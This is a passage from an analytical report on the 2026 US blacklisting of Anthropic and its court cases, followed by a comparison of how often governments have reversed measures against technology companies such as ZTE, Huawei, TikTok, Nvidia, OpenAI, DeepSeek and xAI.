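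The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, while Lin found that it had wanted to make an example of a critic. She relied heavily on Michael's justification, in which he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and on an email he sent Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation. "I think we are very close here," Michael wrote about a new contract. He would be unlikely to want a deal with a company he believed might sabotage military software.

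The government replied that Anthropic and Amodei had long campaigned for AI safety, but that it acted only when the company refused to remove its usage restrictions. The timing supports this argument, and the refusal was probably necessary for the blacklisting. But it does not explain why the Pentagon tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor when it could have just bought from another company. The Pentagon's complaints about press coverage help explain that.

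Government lawyers also argued that AI models are too large and opaque to inspect like hardware. At the Washington hearing in May, Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The argument's weakness is that it applies to every supplier of large AI models. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other large models, which left the government's distrust of Anthropic as the only difference.

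### Where the cases stood in December 2026

| Measure | What it did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Blocked since 26 March; ruled unlawful on 27 August |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Blocked since 26 March; ruled unlawful on 27 August |
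| Section 3252 designation | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems | Blocked since 26 March; ruled unlawful on 27 August |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Excludes Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on them | In force; upheld on 25 September |

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favoured the government. These show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but not how often it declines to. Even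 if the court rehears the case, the designation will stay in force unless the judges suspend it or strike it down.

The California judgment was not necessarily final either. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios expected the government to appeal. An earlier appeal, against the March injunction, had been on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The courts have annulled most of the blacklisting, but the government has retracted none of it. The blacklisting has softened somewhat in practice, though. By April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use Anthropic's Mythos model, according to press reports cited in Lin's judgment.

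### What Anthropic stood to lose

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. It estimated that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

By late March, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. The damage had already spread beyond defence, as one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

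These figures come from Anthropic, which had to prove serious harm to win an injunction. The government offered no evidence against them, but that does not independently confirm them. Inquiries from worried customers also do not necessarily mean lost sales. Anthropic's forecast remains untested because it assumed that all the measures would take effect, which the injunction prevented.

The direct loss of Pentagon business has a clearer upper limit. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much in little more than half a day. Accounts also conflict on whether Anthropic lost the contract at all. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government told Lin that it had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts. Lin said the contracts remained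 in place because of her injunction.

In mid-June the Pentagon announced that it had shifted at least two thirds of its AI workflows away from Anthropic's models, Fortune reported. Officials had an obvious reason to show that they could manage without the company, because its staff were in Washington at the time to argue against the export restrictions. The officials did not define a workflow, so the share of spending that moved could be much higher or lower than two thirds. The figure also implies that up to a third of the workflows still ran on Claude three and a half months after Hegseth's announcement.

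The larger commercial threat came from companies that build Claude into products they sell to the government. In May the design software maker Figma told investors that the dispute could hurt its government sales, because Claude powers the AI features in products it sells to federal agencies. The risk depended on a ban taking effect and Figma failing to replace Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). Finding a replacement would reduce Figma's loss but increase Anthropic's. Trade associations told the court that the measures had already led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships.

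Some contractors may stop using Anthropic's products even where the law still allows them. After the September ruling, attorneys at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using the products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). For a contractor with both military and civilian customers, using another AI supplier for everything is simpler than proving that Claude was not used for the military work.

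### Growth during the same months

Anthropic still grew very fast. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, and its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. It held its record IPO less than two months after losing in Washington.

AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that Amazon also raised the value of its Anthropic shares in its second-quarter accounts. The increase is hardly independent evidence, because the new valuation would largely reflect the price other investors paid in May.

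The dispute may even have attracted some customers. On 28 February, the day after the designation, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's US store, according to Booth. Free downloads bring in little money directly, and Booth named Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as one of the company's fastest-growing products. But the refusal that lost Anthropic military sales could have improved its reputation with people who dislike surveillance or autonomous weapons.

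Government lawyers argued that Anthropic's rising valuation showed it had not suffered serious harm. Lin answered that the valuation had risen while her injunction was protecting the company. This is a good answer for Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which were in effect for only 27 days, but a weaker one for the exclusion from Pentagon work, which continued throughout under the 2018 law. The growth shows that Anthropic could prosper under that narrower exclusion, but not that it would have prospered under the full blacklisting.

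### Why revenue cannot reveal the loss

The blacklisting cost Anthropic the difference between its actual revenue and what its revenue would have been otherwise. Anthropic is growing too fast for anyone to estimate the second figure precisely.

Growth of 45% to $16.8 billion implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion. Suppose that without the designation, revenue would have grown by 50%. The loss in the third quarter would then be:

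**$11.6 billion × 1.50 − $16.8 billion = $0.6 billion**

Over a year, a loss of that size would exceed $2 billion, which is on the scale Anthropic warned the court about. But it would lower one quarter's growth by only five percentage points, and no forecaster could have predicted Anthropic's growth that accurately, so the true effect could equally be close to zero.

Growth in Anthropic's valuation could also hide a loss from the dispute. The valuation more than doubled in the three months to May. If the dispute lowered it by a tenth, the company would otherwise have been worth about $1.07 trillion that month.

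Anthropic's share of business customers would be a somewhat better measure than its sales, which rise with overall demand for AI. But its share could still rise for unrelated reasons, such as a better programming tool. A large gain among civilian companies could also hide a heavy loss among defence contractors, who make up a small part of the market.

A convincing estimate of the direct loss would compare how spending on Claude changed after 27 February at companies with Pentagon contracts and at similar companies without them. It would miss losses from civilian customers who were also frightened off. Anthropic has the sales records for such a comparison but has not published one.

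The available evidence suggests that Anthropic lost some government business and at least one valuable piece of civilian work, but that these losses were too small to stop its growth. A loss of several billion dollars is possible but unproven.

### Why winning in court was not enough

Anthropic's victory in August removed the broadest measures but left the designation under the 2018 law in place. The government needed only one of its two legal bases to keep Claude out of military work. Lawfare had suggested early on that Hegseth's public statements could ruin the government's defence. The statements badly hurt that defence in San Francisco, but a defeat there could not decide the case in Washington.

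Even victories in both courts would not guarantee Anthropic any sales. Lin said the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier and lawfully end its contracts with the company. A court can stop officials from punishing a supplier, but it generally cannot make them buy the supplier's product. Nor can it make contractors return once they have rebuilt their software around another model.

How long the measure lasts therefore depends partly on whether either side has a reason to give way. Anthropic would have to drop the two prohibitions. According to Lin's judgment, the company's position is that removing them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded." Anthropic had also said publicly that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its mind. If it signed after that, employees and customers would have reason to doubt its other safety commitments, and other governments might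 try the same pressure.

In return, the company would at most regain access to a military market that is small compared with its civilian business. In the California case, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. If officials truly believed this, they would still have distrusted the company after it accepted their terms. Michael's email suggests that signing might have been enough in early March, but by the summer Anthropic could not be sure what it would get for a concession.

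If the Pentagon yielded, a supplier could refuse lawful military uses and keep its contract. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic would encourage other developers to ask for their own. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the best argument for the government, which is that the military cannot plan around a product if its maker reserves control over lawful missions. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that companies may criticise it and decline its business.

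Holding out also had drawbacks for the Pentagon. Hegseth himself had said Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and replacing it took months of work. But much of that work only had to be done once, and by mid-June the Pentagon had already done a large part of it. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI had agreed to supply the military, so officials had an alternative from the start. And if the reports about the National Security Agency are right, the government could keep the designation and still use Anthropic's best model where it needed it most.

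The June dispute was easier to settle because the government objected to a flaw that engineers could at least partly fix. Better safeguards cannot settle the Pentagon dispute, which is about who decides how the military uses Claude.

A compromise still seemed possible just after the designation. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed it, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language. The same day, the press published an internal memo in which Amodei accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of lying about their agreement. The leak may have ended the talks, but the court record does not establish why they failed. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

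## How often have governments reversed measures against technology companies?

One of Anthropic's two disputes with the US government in 2026 was settled after 18 days, and the other was still unresolved after nine months. Earlier cases give some idea of which outcome is more typical. The table covers twelve measures against technology companies since 2018.

| Measure | Start | Time until it changed | Outcome | What the company gave |
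|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on supplies to ZTE | 15 April 2018 | 89 days | Settlement | $1 billion fine, $400 million in escrow, new board, ten years of monitoring |
| Huawei on the US Entity List | 16 May 2019 | No removal in at least six years | Stands, with some licences | Nothing |
| Xiaomi on a US military list | 14 January 2021 | 57 days to an injunction, 131 to removal | Retraction | Nothing |
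| TikTok divestment law | 24 April 2024 | 9 months to non-enforcement, 21 to a sale | Softening, then settlement | Control of its US business |
| US licence rule for Nvidia's H20 chip | 9 April 2025 | About 4 months | Softening | An expected 15% of revenue, not set down in a regulation |
| Italy's suspension of ChatGPT | 31 March 2023 | 28 days | Settlement | Privacy notice, opt-out from training, age checks |
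| Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI | 2 November 2024 | 16 months | Annulment | Nothing |
| Italy's block on DeepSeek | 30 January 2025 | Still in force in March 2026 | Stands | Nothing |
| South Korea's pause on DeepSeek downloads | 15 February 2025 | 72 days | Settlement | New privacy terms |
| Indonesia's block on Grok | 10 January 2026 | 22 days | Settlement | Written commitment and safeguards |
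| Malaysia's block on Grok | 11 January 2026 | 12 days | Settlement | Safeguards |
| FTC order against Rytr | 16 December 2024 | About a year | Retraction | Nothing |

Ten of the twelve measures changed, five of them within three months. Six of the ten ended in settlements, and governments retracted only two, those against Xiaomi and Rytr.

### Trade and security measures

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, depended on American chips and software. In March 2017 it settled charges that it had broken US sanctions on Iran and North Korea. The settlement included a denial order, which bans a company from receiving US exports, but the order was suspended for seven years as long as ZTE met the settlement's terms. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) activated the order on 15 April 2018. ZTE had told the government that it had disciplined the employees responsible, but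 it had paid them bonuses instead, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018).

Within a month of the ban, ZTE had halted its main operations. President Trump then announced on Twitter that he was working with China's president to get the company back into business. Under a June settlement, ZTE paid $1 billion, placed another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior management, and accepted compliance monitors chosen by the department for ten years. The department again suspended the denial order for ten years, and it lifted the ban on 13 July.

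These terms were too harsh for the outcome to count as a retraction, but they don't fully explain it, because ZTE could have offered the same money and resignations in April. The difference was the president's interest in a deal. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts ban on ZTE* (2018) noted that lifting the ban was a key demand of the Chinese government during trade talks. The US Senate voted in June to restore the penalties, but Congress dropped the provision from the final law.

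Huawei is another Chinese telecommunications company that was accused of violating sanctions on Iran. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US products. The department almost immediately softened the measure with a temporary general licence, which it kept renewing until August 2020. By then it had also extended the rules to chips made abroad with American equipment. The Biden administration kept Huawei on the list and in 2024 revoked some of the licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell to it.

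Even so, a good deal of trade continued. Documents released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee showed that the department approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021, though not all of that would have become sales. A measure can stay formally in force for years and still be much weaker in practice than its text suggests.

Huawei never got a settlement like ZTE's. One likely reason is that US officials saw Huawei's role in 5G networks as a security threat in itself, and a fine would not have changed that.

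The smartphone maker Xiaomi avoided a US investment ban by suing. On 14 January 2021, six days before Trump left office, the Pentagon put it on a list of companies it considered linked to the Chinese military. Americans would have had to stop buying Xiaomi's shares and later sell those they held. The Pentagon's evidence included Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and a state award to its founder. A federal judge found this evidence insufficient and blocked the designation on 12 March, three days before the ban on purchases would have begun. The Biden administration did not appeal, and in May it agreed with Xiaomi that the court should vacate the designation. The court did so on 25 May.

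The end of Xiaomi's designation is better described as a retraction than an annulment. A court order formally ended the designation, but the judge had previously only suspended it, and the government then chose not to defend it further. Xiaomi made no known concession in return.

#### Nvidia's chips and the two governments

Nvidia designed the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market, to stay within earlier US export limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company it needed a licence to sell the chip there. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments in a quarter in which it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s (Nvidia, 2025).

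The two sides reached a general agreement in mid-July, and BIS issued the first licences in August, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump again (Heise's *USA grants first licenses for export of Nvidia GPUs to China*). The government expected to receive 15% of the revenue from these sales. Fortune (2025) reported that at the end of August the government still had not published a regulation requiring the payment, and that Nvidia had warned investors that such a request could lead to lawsuits.

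This is a borderline case between a settlement and a softening. The company had publicly agreed to share revenue, and a binding payment would have made this a settlement. But no rule required the company to pay, and the licence requirement stayed in force, so softening fits better.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. On 13 January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for these exports case by case instead of generally refusing them. Applicants had to show that the exports would not reduce the supply available to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory had tested the chips (BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026)).

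Few H200 chips reached China for months. The United States cleared ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had shipped when Huang travelled to Beijing with Trump to ask for Chinese approval, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. On 14 July the head of BIS told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent started in August, after China began granting import licences case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, argued that the deliveries came too late because Chinese-made chips had taken over the market.

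Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data centre chips to China in its third quarter, then told analysts in November that it had stopped shipping them and that its forecast included no such sales (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). The US government had eased its measure twice, but Nvidia still sold less than in the quarter when the government introduced the licence rule. A company can win a reversal without regaining its customers, in this case partly because another government had its own reasons to restrict the trade.

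#### TikTok

TikTok's American business survived two attempts to ban it. President Trump ordered restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app in August 2020, courts blocked them, and President Biden revoked the orders in June 2021. In April 2024 Congress passed a law barring app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless its owner, ByteDance, sold the US business by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline.

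TikTok went offline for American users for a few hours. On 20 January, Trump returned to office and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, a delay he extended repeatedly. A president cannot repeal an act of Congress, so this softened the measure rather than reversing it, and companies such as Apple and Google had to decide whether to rely on a promise not to enforce the law.

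The delay ended with a sale in January 2026. A new joint venture led by American and other outside investors took over the US business, and ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's 20% ceiling for Chinese ownership. The sale was a settlement in that ByteDance gave up control, as the law required. How much control it gave up is debatable, because the venture still licenses TikTok's recommendation algorithm from ByteDance.

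### Consumer and data protection measures

Less than two weeks after suspending ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, set conditions for ending the suspension. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 12 April 2023, set a deadline of 30 April for most of them. OpenAI met that deadline two days early, giving users a privacy notice, a way to keep their data out of training and an age check. The Garante said it had lifted the ban because of the added transparency and rights (ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023)).

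The Garante continued its investigation after the settlement ended the suspension. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training its models without a proper legal basis and partly for failing to run the public information campaign the regulator had ordered in 2023. The regulator also ordered a new six-month campaign in the Italian media.

OpenAI asked Rome's civil court to annul the data protection authority's decision to fine it. The court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Advant Nctm, explains that the judges considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, which concerned jurisdiction. Under EU rules, the authority in the country where a company has its European base leads cross-border cases.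 Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish company as that base in February 2024, nine months before the fine.

The Garante argued that the violations happened before OpenAI had its Irish base. The court held that the date of the violations did not matter, and that the Garante should have passed the unfinished case to the Irish regulator, as other national authorities had done. It made both sides share the costs because the legal question was new. The judgment does not clear OpenAI of the violations, and the Irish regulator could still pursue the same complaints.

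Regulatory action against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, had very different results in two countries within a few months. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek's makers how they handled Italians' data. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, which the Garante (2025) called "entirely unsatisfactory". On 30 January 2025 it imposed a definitive limit on processing Italian users' data, effective immediately (D'Ottavio, *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*).

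When Italy blocked DeepSeek, the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people who had already downloaded it could still use it and the website still worked, according to Longo in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. The ban was still in force in March 2026.

In South Korea, DeepSeek agreed to pause new downloads while it worked with the data protection commission (PBS's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025)). The commission found that the company had sent users' data and prompts abroad without permission. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, let users refuse the transfers, and returned to the app stores on 28 April. The commission told The Sun Malaysia that DeepSeek had followed the recommendations at least in part.

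Governments blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, after people used it to make sexualised images of women and children. DW reported that Indonesia blocked it on a Saturday and Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines announced a ban four days later. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that officials presented these blocks as conditional from the start, with access to return once xAI complied with local law and added stronger safeguards.

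Malaysia lifted its block on Grok on 23 January, two days after officials met representatives of X, the social network through which most people use the chatbot. The regulator said X had confirmed that the safeguards were in place, but it didn't say what they were (The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026)). The week before, X had announced that it would stop users from making images of people in bikinis or underwear wherever such images are illegal. Indonesia waited until 1 February and got a written commitment. A ministry official called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process" (Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026)).

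It is hard to measure how much X conceded to either country, because it faced inquiries in Europe and elsewhere at the same time and would probably have restricted the images anyway. Each government could therefore claim a success that was partly due to the other.

#### An order that the regulator no longer believed in

Rytr is a small American company whose AI writes text for subscribers, including drafts of product reviews. The FTC accused it in September 2024 of giving people a tool for deceiving consumers. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service for writing reviews. The commission's outgoing Democratic majority approved the order on 16 December 2024 over the objections of its two Republican members, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak.

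Ferguson became chairman a month later. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and undo those that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC set the Rytr order aside on 22 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). The agency asked Rytr only to consent to skipping the usual notice period.

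The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* relies mainly on legal arguments. The original complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, or that the company knew of such use. The service also had honest uses, such as producing a first draft for a real customer to edit. Much of this reasoning, including a comparison of Rytr to makers of pencils and printers, comes from Ferguson's 2024 dissent. No new facts about Rytr had emerged since then, but the commissioners who had lost the original vote now ran the agency.

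### Counts that do not depend on famous cases

Tracking every measure of a given kind from start to end would give a better estimate of how often governments reverse them. A few groups of cases allow something close to this.

On the day the FTC published its complaint against Rytr, it announced four other cases about deceptive uses or claims of AI. It continued with those four after the change of administration. In the Rytr decision, the FTC cited one of the four, its order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", as an example of enforcement it stands by. The agency therefore retracted one of the five actions, under an administration that was openly looking for AI orders to undo.

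In April 2026, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, settled three investigations into whether AI providers properly warned users that chatbots make things up. DeepSeek, Mistral and the operator of Nova AI offered commitments, which the authority made binding, and none paid a fine, according to PPC Land (2026). DeepSeek accepted these terms even though it had told another Italian regulator that European law did not apply to it.

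#### Data protection cases against AI

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reviews the outcomes of the data protection cases over ChatGPT's launch. Authorities in Italy, Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations. By March 2026, only Italy's authority, the Garante, had reached a final decision, and the court in Rome had just annulled it.

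The only fine was annulled, which gives a reversal rate of 100%, but a single case is nearly worthless as a forecast. The number of investigations that led to no decision is more informative. Some may have moved to Ireland when OpenAI established itself there, and others seem to have stalled. A stalled case does not count as a retraction because there was no measure to withdraw, but the result for the company is much the same.

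#### Large EU fines

Competition law has produced enough judgments to count. By the end of 2025, the EU's courts had ruled on eight fines of more than €200 million that the European Commission had imposed on software, chip and internet companies in cases about abuse of a dominant position.

| Company and year of the fine | Original fine | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2004 | €497 million | Upheld |
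| Microsoft, 2008 | €899 million | Cut to €860 million |
| Intel, 2009 | €1.06 billion | Annulled; a smaller new fine now stands at €237 million |
| Google (shopping), 2017 | €2.42 billion | Upheld |
| Qualcomm, 2018 | €997 million | Annulled |
| Google (Android), 2018 | €4.34 billion | Cut to €4.13 billion |
| Google (advertising), 2019 | €1.49 billion | Annulled |
| Qualcomm, 2019 | €242 million | Cut to €239 million |

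The courts annulled three of the eight fines and reduced another three, so a headline could truthfully report that companies won something in 75% of cases. But none of the three reductions exceeded about 5%. Measured in money, with Intel's replacement fine included, most of the total survived:

**€8.4 billion ÷ €12.0 billion = 70%**

Three annulments in eight cases is a rate of 38%, much higher than one would expect if the Commission's fines were nearly always sound. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. The sample also excludes fines that companies paid without appealing, such as Microsoft's €561 million fine in 2013. Including them would lower the rate.

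Annulment is also slow. Google waited five and a half years for the advertising judgment, and Intel waited 13 years for its own. Annulment does not always end the case, either. The Commission fined Intel again for part of the same conduct. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million data protection fine because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, and it sent the case back to the regulator to reassess.

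#### Dropped US cases and the Entity List

In August 2025, the advocacy group Public Citizen reported that the Trump administration had dropped or halted about a third of the federal investigations and cases against technology companies that were pending when it took office. Public Citizen opposes this policy, and its count covers only publicly known cases. The count includes cryptocurrency firms, and the SEC dropped many cases against them after the administration changed its policy on the whole industry. It also combines early inquiries with lawsuits, and dropping an inquiry is much easier than lifting a ban.

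Cases against the largest companies mostly continued. The FTC took Meta to trial over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and lost in November 2025. Amazon paid $2.5 billion in September 2025 to settle claims about how it signed people up for Prime. A third is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of actions a friendlier administration may drop early on, but not of the chance that it will spare a particular frontier AI developer.

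Removal rates for the Entity List are harder to obtain, because calculating them requires matching every addition in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with any later deletion, and excluding deletions that only correct a name or address. The rate is probably low, because a committee of several departments can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. Listings have no expiry date, so a single department can keep a company on the list indefinitely.

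The Commerce Department sometimes removes a company from its list after the company changes its business. It listed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network monitoring equipment, in February 2024 because Egypt had used the company's products for censorship and surveillance. Eight months later, in what amounted to a demanding settlement, the department removed Sandvine after it had begun to withdraw from dozens of countries.

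### Why remembered cases overstate reversal

People remember a ban that a government lifted because it made news twice, when it began and when it ended. A ban that simply continues stops being news. Suppose governments take 100 measures and reverse 20 of them, and that half of the reversed measures become well known but only a tenth of the others do. The share of reversals among the well-known cases is then:

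**(20 × 0.5) ÷ (20 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.1) = 10 ÷ 18 = 56%**

If reversed measures were five times as likely as lasting ones to appear on a list of well-known cases, a true reversal rate of 20% would look like 56%. The fivefold difference is invented, but the list will overstate the reversal rate whenever reversed measures are better known than lasting ones.

The twelve cases in the opening table have this problem. They include only one Entity List company, Huawei, although the list covers well over a thousand, most of which have never made headlines. If the table included Entity List companies in proportion to their number, lasting measures would far outnumber the rest. Calculating a typical duration from the cases that have ended makes the problem worse. The ten measures that changed did so after a median of about three and a half months, but this excludes Huawei and Italy's block on DeepSeek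 because those measures have lasted.

There is some bias the other way because governments also soften measures quietly, for instance by approving licences. In the United States, licences are confidential unless someone releases the records. Without the documents from Congress, few outsiders would have known how much trade with Huawei continued. Abandoned investigations are similarly hard to see, because an agency that never announced an inquiry has no reason to announce its end. The bias towards famous reversals is probably stronger for formal removal of serious measures, but it is difficult to tell which bias is stronger for softening.

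Forecasters can also be too pessimistic if they compare an action with the wrong cases. In June 2026 FutureSearch wrote that the base rate for actions like the one against Anthropic's models suggested a quick resolution was unlikely, but it gave no count of such actions. The government lifted the order sooner than FutureSearch's median estimate. That speed was surprising compared with Entity List cases but ordinary compared with the suspensions of ChatGPT and Grok.

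### Which measures change

Governments generally ended measures that switched off a product sooner than measures that acted on the company in other ways. They ended four of the five chatbot suspensions within 72 days. Suspensions annoy users immediately, and regulators often publish the conditions for lifting them, as the Garante did. The fine on OpenAI and the order against Rytr each lasted more than a year. Neither locked users out of a service, so there was less pressure to reverse them quickly. Trade and security measures varied most in duration, from 89 days for ZTE to years for Huawei.

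Whether the company can fix the complaint seems to affect reversals more than the severity of the measure does. The ban on ZTE was among the harshest in the table, yet it ended quickly because the complaint was about ZTE's conduct, and the company could pay a fine, replace its managers and accept supervision. Regulators objected to specific features of ChatGPT and Grok, which engineers could change in weeks. Huawei could not make a similar fix because officials distrusted the company itself. TikTok's only fix was a sale, which took 21 months. Anthropic's two disputes differ in the same way.

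A measure over a fixable complaint does not get lifted if the company refuses to fix the problem. DeepSeek's cases in South Korea and Italy come closest to a controlled comparison, because they involved the same app and similar privacy complaints at almost the same time. DeepSeek negotiated in South Korea and returned after 72 days. In Italy it denied that the law applied, and the ban was still in place more than a year later. The comparison isn't perfect, because DeepSeek had agreed to the Korean pause while Italy imposed its order against the company's will, but that difference came partly from how DeepSeek responded.

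Three measures, those against Xiaomi and Rytr and the fine on OpenAI, ended without any concession from the company. Courts had intervened for Xiaomi and OpenAI, and a new administration had taken over in the Xiaomi and Rytr cases. Where neither happened, companies almost always had to offer something. The H20 rule is a partial exception, because the administration that imposed it relaxed it within months in exchange for a payment it had not yet made binding.

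Measures from an administration's last weeks seem especially likely to be reversed. The Pentagon listed Xiaomi six days before a change of president, and the FTC approved the Rytr order five weeks before another. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule creating a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips, and in May Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. In all three cases, the officials who would have had to defend the measure had not chosen it.

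However, a new president won't necessarily drop a measure. The first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, and Biden's officials tightened the restrictions. Both parties saw Huawei as a threat, whereas the FTC's commissioners had split along party lines over Rytr from the start. The opposition party's position when a measure began is a better guide to whether the next administration will drop it than the election result.

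## Do falling share prices make governments back down?

Many investors believe that a government will back down from a measure that hurts the stock market enough. Since 2025 they have called this belief "TACO", short for "Trump always chickens out", when it applies to President Trump. If they are right, a fall in an AI company's shares could help bring an earlier end to the measure that caused it. The belief combines three claims, and each needs different evidence.

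| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The government reversed a measure after prices fell | Dates, and a count of how often it reverses measures when prices hold up |
| Officials gave the fall as a reason | A record of what they said, and some idea of what they gained by saying it |
| The fall caused the reversal | Grounds for thinking that the government would otherwise have kept the measure |

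Some governments change course so often that some of their retreats will follow a market fall by coincidence. Treasury & Risk's *Trump Carries Out One in Four Tariff Threats* (2026) reported on a Bloomberg Economics review of 49 tariff threats and new trade investigations between November 2024 and January 2026. Trump followed through on about a quarter. He had withdrawn or not yet imposed another 43%, some of which he could still have carried out.

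### China's draft limits on online games

On Friday 22 December 2023, China's video game regulator published draft rules that would have made games cap players' spending and stop rewarding them for logging in every day. Tencent's shares fell 12% that day and NetEase's almost 25%, and the industry lost about $80 billion in value, according to *Beijing reportedly removes a key official responsible for video games* (Lim, 2024).

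The regulator softened its tone within a day, promising on Saturday to "further revise and improve" the draft, according to Global Times' *Draft regulation on online gaming aims to promote industry’s healthy development* (2023). On Christmas Day it approved more than a hundred new games. Feng Shixin, the Communist Party official who oversaw the regulator, soon left his post. Reuters' sources said the party had removed him, while South China Morning Post's *Chinese video gaming official steps down after market rout* said he had stepped down.

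On 23 January, the day after the public consultation closed, the regulator removed the draft from its website (Ye (2024), in *China regulator removes draft video game rules from website; shares jump*). It gave no immediate explanation. Zheng (2024), in *China’s Risky Regulation of Video Gaming*, wrote in March that the government had dropped its harshest proposals but still planned tighter rules on how games make money. The draft had never been in force, so officials could drop it without repealing anything.

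The speed of the regulator's statement is good evidence that the fall in share prices mattered, although the statement cited concerns from "all parties" and did not mention share prices. No court or election intervened between Friday and Saturday, and the companies had offered no concessions. But players and developers had also complained, and one analyst told Ye that the reaction from investors, businesses and the public had surprised officials.

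The draft's disappearance a month later has more possible causes. On 22 January the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in mainland China, hit a five-year low and the cabinet called for stronger measures to stabilise the market, according to Caixin's *China’s Premier Calls for More Effective Measures to Stabilize Stock Market* (2024). Li's *Chinese stocks surge as Premier Li Qiang signals ‘forceful’ measures* reported that the sell-off had erased more than $1 trillion that month. Officials may therefore have removed the draft to help the whole market, rather than because of what Tencent and NetEase had lost.

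By midday on 23 January both companies' shares had risen more than 4%, while Hong Kong's main index had risen 2.4%. The shares beat the index by only about 2 percentage points, probably because investors had expected a retreat since December.

### The tariff pause of April 2025

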